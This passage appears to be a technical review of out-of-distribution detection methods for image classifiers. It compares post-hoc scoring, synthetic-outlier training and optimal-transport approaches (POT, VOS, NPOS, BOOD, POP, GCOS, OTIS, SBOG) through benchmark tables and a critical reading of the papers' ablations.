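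A ten-point improvement in the near-OOD average is large for this benchmark, where softmax confidence, energy and GEN are all within two points of one another. POT reached an AUROC of 86.51%, compared with 81.27% for GEN. POT's result is the best for a post-hoc method in the comparison, but it is below the 88.3% that Zhang and colleagues measured for outlier exposure.

However, nearly all of the near-OOD gain comes from CIFAR-10. POT's acceptance rate for CIFAR-10 images is 17 percentage points lower than the next best method's, but its rate for Tiny ImageNet images is less than 3 points lower, even though the OOD images used for tuning come from Tiny ImageNet. POT still accepts more than two in five near-OOD images.

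On the far sets, only DDE comes close to POT. It is slightly better on digits and house numbers but much worse on textures and scenes. On the near sets, DDE's FPR95 is 61.8%, worse than that of softmax confidence.

For ImageNet-1k, Ke and colleagues used two public networks, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. The values below are AUROC in per cent, again alongside the best baseline for each row.

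| OOD data | POT, ViT | Best baseline, ViT | POT, ResNet-50 | Best baseline, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 80.39 | 76.29 (DDE) | 83.37 | 73.11 (ASH) |
| NINCO (near) | 87.51 | 87.28 (RMDS) | 78.13 | 83.37 (ASH) |
| **Near average** | 83.95 | 80.04 (RMDS) | 80.75 | 78.24 (ASH) |
| **Far average** | 96.78 | 93.13 (NAC-UE) | 96.16 | 95.76 (ASH) |

POT has the best average in every case, but its results against the baselines differ between the two near-OOD sets. On SSB-hard, it leads by 4 points with the transformer and by 10 with ResNet-50. On NINCO, it leads by 0.2 points with the transformer but trails ASH, a method that prunes the network's internal activations before scoring, by 5 points with ResNet-50. Eleven of the 21 baselines beat POT on NINCO with ResNet-50, including plain softmax confidence at 79.98%.

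The weaker result on NINCO matters because people selected its images by hand, so it should contain fewer mislabelled ID images than SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images. NINCO is also much smaller, so its images make up less of each batch and have less influence on the batch mean, which may partly explain the weaker result. The claim that POT detects near-OOD images better than earlier methods therefore holds for SSB-hard but is doubtful for NINCO.

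POT's FPR95 is also high on near-OOD images. With the transformer, it accepts 60% of these images for ImageNet-1k, which is better than GEN at 71% and softmax confidence at 82%, but still too high for a reliable filter. On the far sets with ResNet-50, POT and ASH have nearly equal FPR95 values, at 19.9% and 19.7%.

POT has a clear advantage in robustness to how a network was trained. Ke and colleagues repeated the far-OOD test with three ResNet-50 networks whose training included extra techniques for OOD detection. POT's FPR95 stayed between 19.6% and 22.7%, while ASH's rose from 19.7% with ordinary training to between 57% and 79%. A method that performs best on one network can therefore perform poorly on another with the same architecture.

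### What the virtual outliers and the prototypes contribute

Ke and colleagues introduced virtual outliers to catch near-OOD inputs. Their ablation compares the score T alone with the full score, T − T*, on one pairing of ID and OOD data from each of two benchmarks. Subtracting T* lowered FPR95 from 9.06% to 0.89% on one pairing and from 34.48% to 0.67% on the other.

These effects are large, but they were not measured on near-OOD inputs, which the virtual outliers are meant to help detect. Ke and colleagues do not name the OOD datasets in this comparison, but the final values are under 1%, while the full method never gets below 41% on either near-OOD set for CIFAR-100 and averages 60% on those for ImageNet-1k. Values that low fit only the easiest far-OOD sets, such as handwritten digits for CIFAR-100 and perhaps the plant photographs of iNaturalist for ImageNet-1k. The ablation therefore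 shows that virtual outliers help a great deal with inputs already far from the training data. It is unknown how much they contribute to the ten-point gain on near-OOD images.

Some companies release a trained network but keep the training images private, for instance because the images contain personal data. For such cases, Ke and colleagues take the prototypes from the final layer of the classifier. That layer has one column of weights per class, and the logit for a class is the product of its column with the feature vector, plus a constant. Training raises this product for images of the class, so the feature vectors and the column tend to point in the same direction, and the column can serve as a rough prototype. However, the column need not have the same length as the feature vectors, and POT's distances depend on length as well as direction.

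The substitution reduces detection performance surprisingly little on near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD FPR95 rises only from 44.28% to 45.02%, still 9 points better than GEN, which also needs no training data. The far-OOD FPR95 rises more, from 14.35% to 21.26%. On ImageNet-1k with the transformer, near-OOD AUROC falls from 83.95% to 80.42%, about the same as RMDS, the best baseline that uses training data.

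Replacing the feature vectors with the logits makes a similarly small difference on CIFAR-100, where the near-OOD FPR95 becomes 45.68%. If POT detected near-OOD images by measuring precisely how far they lie from the class averages, such crude changes to the averages and to the space itself ought to hurt more. The near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 seems to depend less on the exact position of the prototypes than on the transport plan, the virtual outliers and the batch of test inputs that both use, which stay the same in all these versions.

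## Training a classifier on synthetic outliers

POT adds its virtual outliers after training and leaves the network unchanged. Other researchers use synthetic outliers during training, so the network itself learns to respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. They argue that ordinary training lowers a classifier's confidence only along the borders between the known classes, because it uses no examples from outside those classes. A classifier needs such examples, ideally from just outside the training data, to be unsure there too.

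A classifier's confidence can be high where there are no data because of how its last layer computes the logits. Apart from the bias terms, the logits are proportional to the feature vector, so a feature vector five times as long in the same direction makes the differences between them five times as large. With two classes whose logits differ by 1, the top class has a probability of 73%. Five times as far from the origin, its probability is 99.3%, even if no training image lies nearby. Ordinary training does not correct this, since its loss depends only on the classifier's output for training images.

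Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrated this effect in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*. They trained a ResNet-18 with only two features on images of deer, horses and ships, and plotted its confidence across the feature space. Confidence was high almost everywhere except along the class borders. Where all three classes met, it was still about 60%, whereas a completely uncertain classifier would give each class 33%.

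### Real images as outliers

The most direct remedy is to train on real images of other things. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the usual classification loss for ID images and add a second term for each outlier image x′:

−(1/C) Σ_c log p_c(x′).

Here p_c is the probability of class c, and the term is smallest when all C classes get the same probability. The term has a weight of 0.5 relative to the classification loss.

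For the CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, excluding those that also appear in CIFAR. Ten extra passes through the data raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10. The test outliers came from other datasets, so what the network learned generalised beyond its training outliers. A classifier of house numbers trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis.

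The main objection is that the auxiliary images may not resemble the inputs a system receives in use. Gong and colleagues argue that no collection can cover every kind of OOD input, and that a network may learn to rely on peculiarities of the outliers it trains on. The unremarkable results of outlier exposure on OpenOOD's far sets for CIFAR-100 are consistent with this objection.

Synthetic outliers don't have to be collected, but early results were disappointing. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new OOD images. Outliers from a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary, worked better. But they found that diverse real images were enough to improve detection markedly and worked better than synthetic ones.

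### Sampling the edge of each class

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, revived the idea by making outliers as feature vectors and not as images. A feature vector has a few hundred numbers where an image has thousands, so it is much easier to model. VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, also spares its users the work of collecting a diverse set of outlier images and removing those that show a known class. It works as follows:

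1. Keep a queue of recent feature vectors for each class, up to 1,000 per class.
2. Compute the mean μ_k of each class k, and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share.
3. For each class, draw 10,000 random vectors from the normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ.
4. Keep only the least likely of the 10,000 as a virtual outlier v.
5. Pass v through the last layer to get its logits, and compute its energy, E(v) = −log Σ exp(f_c(v)).
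6. Add an uncertainty loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual classification loss.

The uncertainty loss trains the network to tell outliers from training images by their energy alone:

L = mean over v of −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(E(v)))) ] + mean over x of −log [ exp(−φ(E(x))) / (1 + exp(−φ(E(x)))) ].

The first mean runs over virtual outliers and the second over training images. The function φ is a small neural network that converts an energy into one number. The first fraction is the predicted probability that an input is an outlier, and the second is the predicted probability that it is not. This is ordinary logistic regression with two labels. (A simplified version of the loss in the paper has its two conditions the wrong way round, but the logistic version is correct.)

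Suppose φ returns the energy unchanged. A training image with an energy of −11 then adds almost nothing to the loss, while an outlier with an energy of −7 adds 7.0. If training raises the outlier's energy to 2, its loss falls to 0.13. In practice φ is learned, so the line dividing training images from outliers need not be at zero energy. Liu and colleagues had already trained networks on energy, but their loss required two margins set by hand. At test time, φ(E(x)) is the OOD score.

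Du and colleagues add the uncertainty loss only after two-thirds of the training. Before that, the classes have not formed clear enough clusters for the normal distributions to describe them well.

The distance of these outliers from the class mean depends on the dimension of the feature space. In one dimension, the least likely of 10,000 draws is about four standard deviations from the mean, far outside most of the class. With the 512 features of a ResNet-18, nearly all draws are about the same distance from the mean, after allowing for the different spread in each direction. The least likely draw is only about 12% further out than a typical one. VOS therefore surrounds each class with a thin shell of outliers in all directions, including some towards other classes.

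This placement assumes that the data in a cluster follow a bell-shaped distribution, which Sun and colleagues' test rejected. If a cluster extends further than the model predicts, a virtual outlier can land among real training data.

Du and colleagues found that the placement of synthetic outliers matters, but that even crude outliers can help a lot. They trained an object detector on 20 kinds of object and tested it on images of other objects from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes.

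| Source of outliers | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7 |
| Training features with added noise | 68.0 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 83.7 |
| Pure Gaussian noise as features | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |
| Real images (outlier exposure) | 90.2 |

Outliers too close to the training data seriously harmed the detector by making it less confident about familiar objects. Pure noise, generated without using the shape of the classes, gave almost half the improvement of VOS. Using real images as outliers still worked slightly better than VOS.

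With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, VOS had an average FPR95 of 24.9% on six OOD datasets, compared with 33.0% for the energy score. Other researchers have found less benefit. In Gong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, VOS had an average FPR95 of 59.8%, worse than the 56.1% for the energy score on a network trained without outliers.

### Nearest neighbours in place of normal distributions

NPOS, the method in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023), drops the bell-shape assumption. It uses Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distance to find boundary points, which are training images with few close neighbours in their own class. It then adds Gaussian noise to each boundary point to create several candidate outliers, and keeps those furthest from the training data.

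The outliers therefore fall around the sparse edge of each class, whatever its shape. Both selection steps matter, because adding noise to training features without them did very badly in the VOS experiments. NPOS assumes that sparse regions of the training set mark the edge of a class. This is plausible when each class has many images, but with few images a region may be sparse by chance.

The selection can also fail. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a method for learning new classes one after another, notes that some of the outliers can lie among the training samples. Such outliers have energies far from the values the loss is designed to give outliers, so a few of them can have a large effect on training.

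The reported improvement of NPOS over VOS varies between papers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 46.7% for NPOS and 74.0% for VOS, while Gong and colleagues report 57.5% and 59.8%. The two papers use different networks, and some of their OOD datasets differ.

### Turning outliers back into images

A virtual outlier enters the network at the last layer, so in VOS its loss term can directly update only that layer and φ, not the encoder that turns images into features. An outlier image passes through the whole network, so its loss term can update all of it. This may be one reason why training with real images as outliers worked better than VOS in the object-detection test.

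Dream-OOD, a 2023 method, converts synthetic feature vectors into images. According to Liao and colleagues, it first trains an image encoder whose features match the embeddings of the class names, which are the vectors a text-to-image diffusion model uses to represent those names. It then samples a vector from a low-likelihood region around a class, much as VOS does. This vector replaces the class name in a prompt such as "A picture of a dog", and the diffusion model generates an image from the prompt.

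The outliers are images that share some features of a known class without being good examples of it. The method assumes that an unlikely vector produces an unfamiliar image, and that the diffusion model can generate the right kind of image. Medical scans, for instance, may be too unlike the photographs on which most such models were trained. Liao and colleagues also point out that a low-likelihood vector may not be near a decision boundary, where they expect outliers to be most informative.

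Their own method, BOOD (boundary-based out-of-distribution data generation), looks for the boundary explicitly. It uses the same kind of feature space as Dream-OOD and moves each training feature vector z, with true class y, in small steps:

z ← z + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(z), y)).

Here ℓ is the classification loss, and its gradient with respect to z gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The step size α is 0.015 for every coordinate. BOOD measures each vector's distance to the boundary by counting the steps, up to a limit of 100, before the predicted class flips. It keeps the 5% of vectors that need the fewest steps, moves them until the prediction flips, and then takes c more steps. A diffusion model converts the resulting vectors into images, 1,000 per class, and the final network trains on these images with the loss from VOS.

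These outliers lie between the known classes, slightly on the wrong side of a border. The method assumes that the border region is empty, so a vector just across it belongs to neither class. With too few extra steps the image may still show the original class, and with too many it may show the neighbouring one. Liao and colleagues tried values of c from 0 to 5 and got the best results with 2, but they concede the setting may be hard to tune.

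With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, BOOD had an average FPR95 of 10.7% on five OOD datasets, compared with 40.3% for Dream-OOD. This is a large improvement, but the datasets contain house numbers, textures and scenes, which are all far-OOD. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes, the gain was only about 3 points.

In an ablation, Liao and colleagues selected vectors near the boundary but did not push them across, and AUROC fell to 7.8%, far below the 50% of random guessing. The "outliers" were pictures of the known classes, and the network learned to give such pictures higher OOD scores than it gave to real OOD images. Pushing randomly chosen vectors across the boundary gave an FPR95 of 44.3%, no better than Dream-OOD, so most of BOOD's advantage comes from starting with vectors already close to the boundary.

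### Prototypes for classes that do not exist

Gong and colleagues use no specific outliers. Their method, POP (prototypical outlier proxy, unrelated to POT), adds extra classes to the classifier but gives them no examples. It relies on the tendency of feature vectors to gather around the weight column of their class during training. If the columns are fixed from the start, the designers can decide where each class will go and leave room for unfamiliar inputs.

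The positions come from a tree of the classes. In the tree for CIFAR-10, cats and horses meet at "animal", two levels up, while cats and trucks meet only at the root, three levels up. POP turns a tree distance d into a similarity,

s = 1/(d + 1),

and finds unit vectors whose cosines equal these similarities. The cosine is 1/3 for cats and horses and 1/4 for cats and trucks. Two outlier prototypes, at an assumed distance of 4, have a cosine of 1/5 with every class and with each other. In terms of angles, a truck is 75.5° from a cat and an outlier prototype is 78.5° from it, so the outlier prototypes are placed like two additional classes that are slightly less related to the rest.

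During training, the outlier prototypes appear among the wrong answers for every image, so the network learns to keep known classes away from them. The loss also penalises confusing distant branches of the tree more than confusing close relatives. At test time, the score is the length of the feature vector times its largest logit, and a low score suggests an OOD input. The method assumes, without testing it, that unfamiliar inputs will end up near the empty prototypes, although nothing in training pulls them there. In the experiment with deer, horses and ships, however, one outlier prototype in the middle reduced the confidence where the classes meet from about 60% to about 30%.

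With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Gong and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 16.5% for their method on six datasets, compared with 24.2% for NPOS. However, they report 21.3% in their ablation for what appears to be the same full method, which would reduce the lead from 8 points to 3.

The ablation also suggests that POP benefits more from a well-organised feature space than from its outlier prototypes. An ordinary network scored by its largest logit had an FPR95 of 42.7%. Fixing the class prototypes according to the tree, with no outlier prototypes, reduced it to 27.5%, and adding outlier prototypes reduced it to 23.9%. The special loss accounts for the rest of the improvement. Replacing the tree with random directions gave an FPR95 of 32.4%, about twice that of the full method.

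### Rings on a sphere

The methods so far assume a reasonable number of training images for every class. Many real datasets are long-tailed, with a few common classes and many rare ones. A detector trained on such data tends to confuse rare classes with OOD inputs, because both differ from most of the training data.

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VMF-GOS*, address this case. They rescale all feature vectors to length one, so that the vectors lie on a sphere, and model each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round bell shape on a sphere. Its density is proportional to exp(κ μ·z), where μ is the mean direction of the class and κ says how tightly the class clusters around it. Let t = μ·z be the cosine of the angle between a feature vector and the mean direction. In d dimensions, if κ is large, the quantity

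ξ = 2κ(1 − t)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom, which has mean d − 1 and standard deviation √(2(d − 1)). VMF-GOS draws ξ evenly from the range between two and three standard deviations above the mean. It converts ξ back into a cosine, t = 1 − ξ/(2κ), picks a random unit vector v at right angles to μ, and forms the outlier

z = tμ + √(1 − t²) v.

The outliers form a ring around each class at a nearly constant angle from its mean direction. With d = 129 and κ = 500, for example, a typical feature vector is about 29° from the mean direction and the outliers are 33° to 35° from it. The ring is closer to the data than the outliers of VOS are. If the model is right, about 3% of the class's own images lie at or beyond the ring's inner edge, compared with about 0.01% for VOS.

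Every class gets the same number of outliers, however rare it is. The contrastive part of the loss treats them as additional wrong classes, so they also help train the encoder. Another part is the same energy loss as in VOS. The method's weak point is its estimate of μ and κ. In CIFAR100-LT, the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the most common class has 500 images and the rarest has 5, which is very few for locating a ring in a high-dimensional space.

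Peng and colleagues report an average AUROC of 77.1% for VMF-GOS on CIFAR100-LT, against 76.3% for PATT, a method for long-tailed data that trains with real outlier images. Matching PATT without any outlier images is a good result, but the difference is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR10-LT, VMF-GOS reached 91.7%, while EAT, another method that trains with real outliers, reached 92.9%.

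The result also depends on a test-time adjustment that VMF-GOS borrows from ODIN. It changes each test image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, which tends to rise more for ID images. When Peng and colleagues used the plain energy score without the adjustment, AUROC on CIFAR100-LT was only 70.3%, slightly below the 71.5% of a network with no correction for rare classes. The outliers alone therefore do not explain the result.

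### Directions in which the data hardly vary

VOS and VMF-GOS choose the direction of each outlier at random. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that some directions are much better than others. The feature vectors of a class vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Where they hardly vary, a short step is enough to reach a point where no training image lies, while staying close to the class average.

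Their method, GCOS, applies principal component analysis to the recent feature vectors of each class, which gives a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. It sets aside the leading directions that together account for 90% of the variance. Outliers come from the rest:

z = μ ± αv,

where μ is the class average, v one of the low-variance directions, and α the distance to move.

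GCOS chooses α with a rule borrowed from conformal prediction, which judges how strange a new example is by comparing its score with the scores of held-out examples. GCOS computes the Mahalanobis distances of held-out ID images and takes the 95th and 99th percentiles. It then searches for the two values of α at which the outlier's distance equals these percentiles, and draws α at random between them. The usual statistical guarantees of conformal prediction do not apply because the held-out images influence the training, and Karzanov and Detyniecki use the rule only as a heuristic.

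These outliers are very unusual in a single direction, even though their percentiles seem mild. If the 128 features used in the main experiments were normally distributed, a typical image would deviate from the class average by about one standard deviation in each of 128 directions, for a total distance of about 11.3 standard deviations. A GCOS outlier has a total distance of 12.5 to 13, all of it in one direction. The data vary so little in that direction that the outlier can still be close to the class average in ordinary distance.

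GCOS assumes that unfamiliar inputs differ from known ones in ways that known inputs hardly differ from each other. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, its outliers were concentrated on the outer sides of neighbouring clusters, while VOS's outliers also filled the space between the clusters. BOOD does nearly the opposite of GCOS, looking for outliers between the classes.

The training loss compares each ID image with an outlier and penalises the network unless the outlier's energy is higher by a margin, which adapts to the spread of the ID scores. (The printed score lacks the minus sign of the energy, presumably by mistake. Taken literally, it would train the network to do the reverse.)

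Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on four datasets whose OOD images resemble the ID images, such as unfamiliar dog breeds and eye diseases. GCOS had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 86.2% for VOS and 92.0% for NCIS, a more elaborate successor of Dream-OOD. When they repeated the GCOS experiments with five random seeds, the average was 91.4%, still well above VOS but slightly below NCIS. On common tests with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, GCOS had a lower average AUROC than VOS, 78.5% against 80.8%.

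### Computation and accuracy

The methods that work with feature vectors usually need little compute. Gong and colleagues timed three of them with CIFAR-10 on one graphics card. Training took 9 seconds for POP, 22 for VOS and 65 for NPOS. These times are probably for a single pass through the data. At test time, POP and VOS took under 6 seconds on a set of scene photographs, and NPOS took 107 because it compares every test image with the training data.

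Generating outliers as images takes much longer. Liao and colleagues found that BOOD and Dream-OOD each took about 16.7 hours in total on CIFAR-100. Generating 100,000 outlier images took 7.5 hours, and training the final network took another 8.5. BOOD's search for the boundary added only a few minutes.

GCOS avoids generating images, but the time it takes grows with the number of classes. Karzanov and Detyniecki measured 0.38 seconds per training batch to create outliers for a hundred classes, which adds about ten minutes to each pass through the 1,600 batches of ImageNet-100. A thousand classes took 3.8 seconds per batch, and the full ImageNet-1k has about ten times as many batches, so each pass would take some 17 hours longer. A practical version at that scale would have to create outliers for only some of the classes at a time. Peng and colleagues give no timings for VMF-GOS, but drawing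 a point on a ring takes only a few vector operations.

Training on outliers can also make the classifier worse at its original task. Liao and colleagues compared the percentage of ID test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 79.0 | 87.6 |
| Generative adversarial network | 70.1 | 79.5 |
| VOS | 78.6 | 87.5 |
| NPOS | 78.2 | 85.4 |
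| Dream-OOD | 78.9 | 87.5 |
| BOOD | 78.0 | 87.9 |

The adversarial network lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points. The other methods lowered it by at most 2.3 points, with the largest drop for NPOS on ImageNet-100. BOOD lost a point on CIFAR-100, where it improved detection most, and nothing on ImageNet-100. Du and colleagues found that VOS lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 94.8% to 94.7%.

The closest comparison for GCOS comes from object detection, where its precision on known objects was 48.8%, against 48.7% for a detector trained without outliers. Gong and colleagues do not report ID accuracy for POP, a notable gap because POP replaces the classifier's learned weights with fixed ones. On CIFAR100-LT, VMF-GOS had the highest accuracy of the methods compared, 51.0% against 50.1% for PATT, but part of its loss function corrects for rare classes and would raise accuracy even without outliers.

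## Placing synthetic outliers by optimal transport

VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD place outliers where the training data are sparse. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, argue that sparsity alone is a poor guide. A feature vector can lie in a sparse region because it is just outside a known class, where an outlier is useful, but also because it has moved towards another class or because no meaningful image corresponds to it. They propose using optimal transport to place the outliers, as do Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*.

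The earlier *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses transport only to limit how far training outliers may move from real ones. It starts from real outlier images and trains on the worst-case distribution within a Wasserstein ball around them, which contains every distribution within a fixed transport cost of the real outliers. The method still requires someone to collect those images.

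### Borders between transport cells

Tang and colleagues' method, OTIS (optimal transport-induced OOD samples), needs only the training data. It transports continuous random noise to the training images. Because the noise is continuous, almost every noise point sends all its mass to one training image, as in Monge's version of the problem. The points sent to the same image form a cell.

Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1 and there are three training vectors, at 0, 0.2 and 4. The transport map must send a third of the mass to each vector, so the borders between the cells are at 1/3 and 2/3. Crossing the first border changes the destination by 0.2, while crossing the second changes it by 3.8. The large jump marks the gap between two clusters of training data.

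Such jumps are a nuisance in image generation. Mustafi (2021), in *Convex Smoothed Autoencoder-Optimal Transport model*, describes AE-OT, a 2020 generator that uses this kind of transport to turn noise into images. Noise from near a sharp jump produces a mixture of two kinds of image, such as a digit that is part 5 and part 6, and AE-OT discards it. OTIS solves the transport problem in the same way but seeks out the mixtures:

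1. Train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. Encode each of the n training images as a vector y_i, with 256 numbers for small images and 1,024 for ImageNet.
2. Draw many random points z from a uniform distribution. Assign each one to the training vector with the highest value of ⟨y_i, z⟩ + h_i, where ⟨y_i, z⟩ is the inner product and h_i is an offset that controls the size of the cell.
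3. Adjust the offsets until every cell contains about 1/n of the random points. The cells are then those of the optimal transport for squared distance.
4. For each pair of neighbouring cells, measure the angle between y_i and y_j, which says how sharply the direction of transport turns at the border. Keep the 10% of borders with the widest angles.
5. For each of these borders, mix the two training vectors: ŷ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j. The weight λ comes from a fresh random point, and is larger the closer that point is to the centre of cell i compared with the centre of cell j.
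6. Decode ŷ into an image.
7. Train the classifier on batches that are half training images and half outliers. For the outliers, the loss is that of outlier exposure, which pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.)

Every OTIS outlier lies on the straight line between two encoded training images. In a space of 256 dimensions, a random point is usually about equally far from both cell centres, so most outliers should be close to an even mixture. The pairs are chosen without class labels, so some outliers may mix two images of the same class, though the wide angles make this less likely.

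The outliers seem to be close to the training data and difficult for an ordinary classifier. Tang and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance, which is low when two sets of images have similar statistics. The distance to CIFAR-10 was 2.45 for the OTIS images, compared with 5.73 for the real images used in outlier exposure. A classifier with ordinary training had an average confidence of 91% on the OTIS images.

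### Lower confidence and more errors

Tang and colleagues mainly report the classifier's average confidence on OOD images, which should be low. They also use confidence as an OOD score and report its FPR95. The table compares ordinary training with OTIS on some of their test sets, in per cent. The classroom images come from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

| ID data | OOD images | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, OTIS | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, OTIS |
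|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 84.2 | 13.2 | 59.5 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 77.2 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 86.3 | 48.8 | 66.5 | 36.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 48.3 | 9.3 | 71.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 55.0 | 40.6 | 78.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 57.4 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 35.8 | 31.0 | 52.8 | 49.2 |
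| ImageNet | Textures | 46.5 | 38.8 | 66.1 | 66.5 |

OTIS lowers confidence on house numbers almost to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes. Its effect on textures is much weaker, especially with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. On ImageNet, the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets fell by only 2 points, from 65.2% to 63.2%.

The results may be uneven because every outlier passes through the decoder and no training image does. The network could therefore partly learn to recognise the decoder's blur, much as the networks of Hendrycks and colleagues memorised a noise pattern. Consistent with this, OTIS also lowered confidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, from 93% to 71%. Tang and colleagues count these images as OOD and the drop as a success, but under OpenOOD's definition the images are ID because they still show the known classes.

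OTIS also makes the classifier worse at its original task. The table gives the percentage of ID test images that each network classified wrongly.

| ID data | Ordinary training | VOS | Outlier exposure | OTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.79 | 5.81 | 6.80 | 7.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.03 | 23.56 | 25.63 | 27.73 |
| ImageNet | 23.87 | 24.73 | not tested | 26.43 |

Tang and colleagues' method causes 30% more errors on CIFAR-10 and nearly five more errors per hundred images on CIFAR-100, although they write that it does not sacrifice accuracy. VOS, Dream-OOD and BOOD lose less accuracy than this, while NPOS lost about as much on ImageNet-100 as OTIS did on ImageNet. Such a loss may be worth accepting if a confident answer to an unfamiliar input would have serious consequences, but for many uses it would not be.

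On ImageNet, OTIS also made the classifier more overconfident about familiar images. Its average confidence on them rose from 79.7% to 88.9% while its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.6%, so the gap between the two grew from 3.6 to 15.3 points. Tang and colleagues report a calibration error of 2.7% for the same network. Calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

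Tang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to mix, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Choosing the widest-angle borders reduced confidence on OOD images the most, followed by choosing random borders and then by mixing without any borders. The choice of pairs therefore matters, but the angle depends only on the two training vectors. Transport determines only which cells are neighbours and where their centres are. The paper did not include the natural control, a version that picks wide-angle pairs directly without transport, so it is unclear how much the cells contribute.

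### The Sinkhorn outlier energy

Sun and Liu's method, SBOG (Sinkhorn boundary outlier generation), uses transport to score individual points. For a candidate z and training feature vectors z_1, …, z_n, it computes the Sinkhorn outlier energy

E(z) = −ε log [ (1/n) Σ exp(−d(z, z_i)/ε) ],

where d is a distance and ε > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. (It has nothing to do with the energy of the logits.) A high value means that the training data give the point little support.

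The energy is the answer to a small transport problem. A candidate at z must receive one unit of mass from the training vectors, which supply it in shares w_1, …, w_n that add up to one. Sun and Liu prove that

E(z) = min over w of [ Σ w_i d(z, z_i) + ε Σ w_i log(n w_i) ].

The first sum is the transport cost. The second penalizes unequal shares and is zero when every w_i is 1/n. The best shares are proportional to exp(−d(z, z_i)/ε), so nearby training vectors supply most of the mass.

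This problem is one-sided because the candidate must receive a fixed total amount, while each training vector can send any amount. In the two-sided version with a single recipient, every training vector would have to send 1/n, and the cost would be the average distance. The shares have the same form as a column of Feng and colleagues' transport plan, but without the factors a_i through which the other test inputs influence the column. A single formula gives the result, so the Sinkhorn algorithm is not needed.

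As ε approaches zero, the largest term in the average dominates, and E(z) becomes the distance to the nearest training vector. As ε grows, exp(−d/ε) approaches 1 − d/ε, and E(z) becomes the average distance to all of them. The table illustrates this range with two training points on a line, at 0 and 4, and d as the ordinary distance. It gives the energy of a point near one training point, a point midway between the two, and a point far outside.

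| ε | z = 0.2 | z = 2 | z = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 3.68 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 4.80 |
| Without limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

At ε = 1, the average in the formula for the near point is (exp(−0.2) + exp(−3.8))/2 = 0.42, so its energy is −log 0.42 = 0.87. The near point takes 97% of its mass from the training point at 0. Its transport cost is 0.30 and its penalty is 0.57, which add up to the energy of 0.87. For the far point, the average is 0.025 and the energy is 3.68.

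With a very large ε, the point at 2, in the middle of a gap, has the same energy as the point at 0.2, which is beside a training point. Smoothing this much hides the empty regions between clusters. If there is too little smoothing, the energy depends on one neighbour, and Sun and Liu found that decisions about which candidates to accept then became unstable.

If d is the squared distance, the energy is a familiar quantity in disguise. Each term exp(−‖z − z_i‖²/ε) is a Gaussian bump around a training vector, with standard deviation √(ε/2). The average of such bumps, up to a constant factor, is a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate how densely data are packed around a point. Hence

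E(z) = −ε log(estimated density at z) + a constant.

The energy rises exactly when the estimated density falls, so ranking points by energy is the same as ranking them by low density.

Sun and Liu acknowledge this, but call it a special case and say that the two scores differ outside it. However, their image experiments appear to fall within it, because they compute the energies with cosine distance on vectors of length one, for which cosine distance is half the squared distance. With their setting of ε = 0.05, the energy is equivalent to a density estimate with bumps of standard deviation √0.05 ≈ 0.22. The argument that low density isn't enough therefore also applies to the energy.

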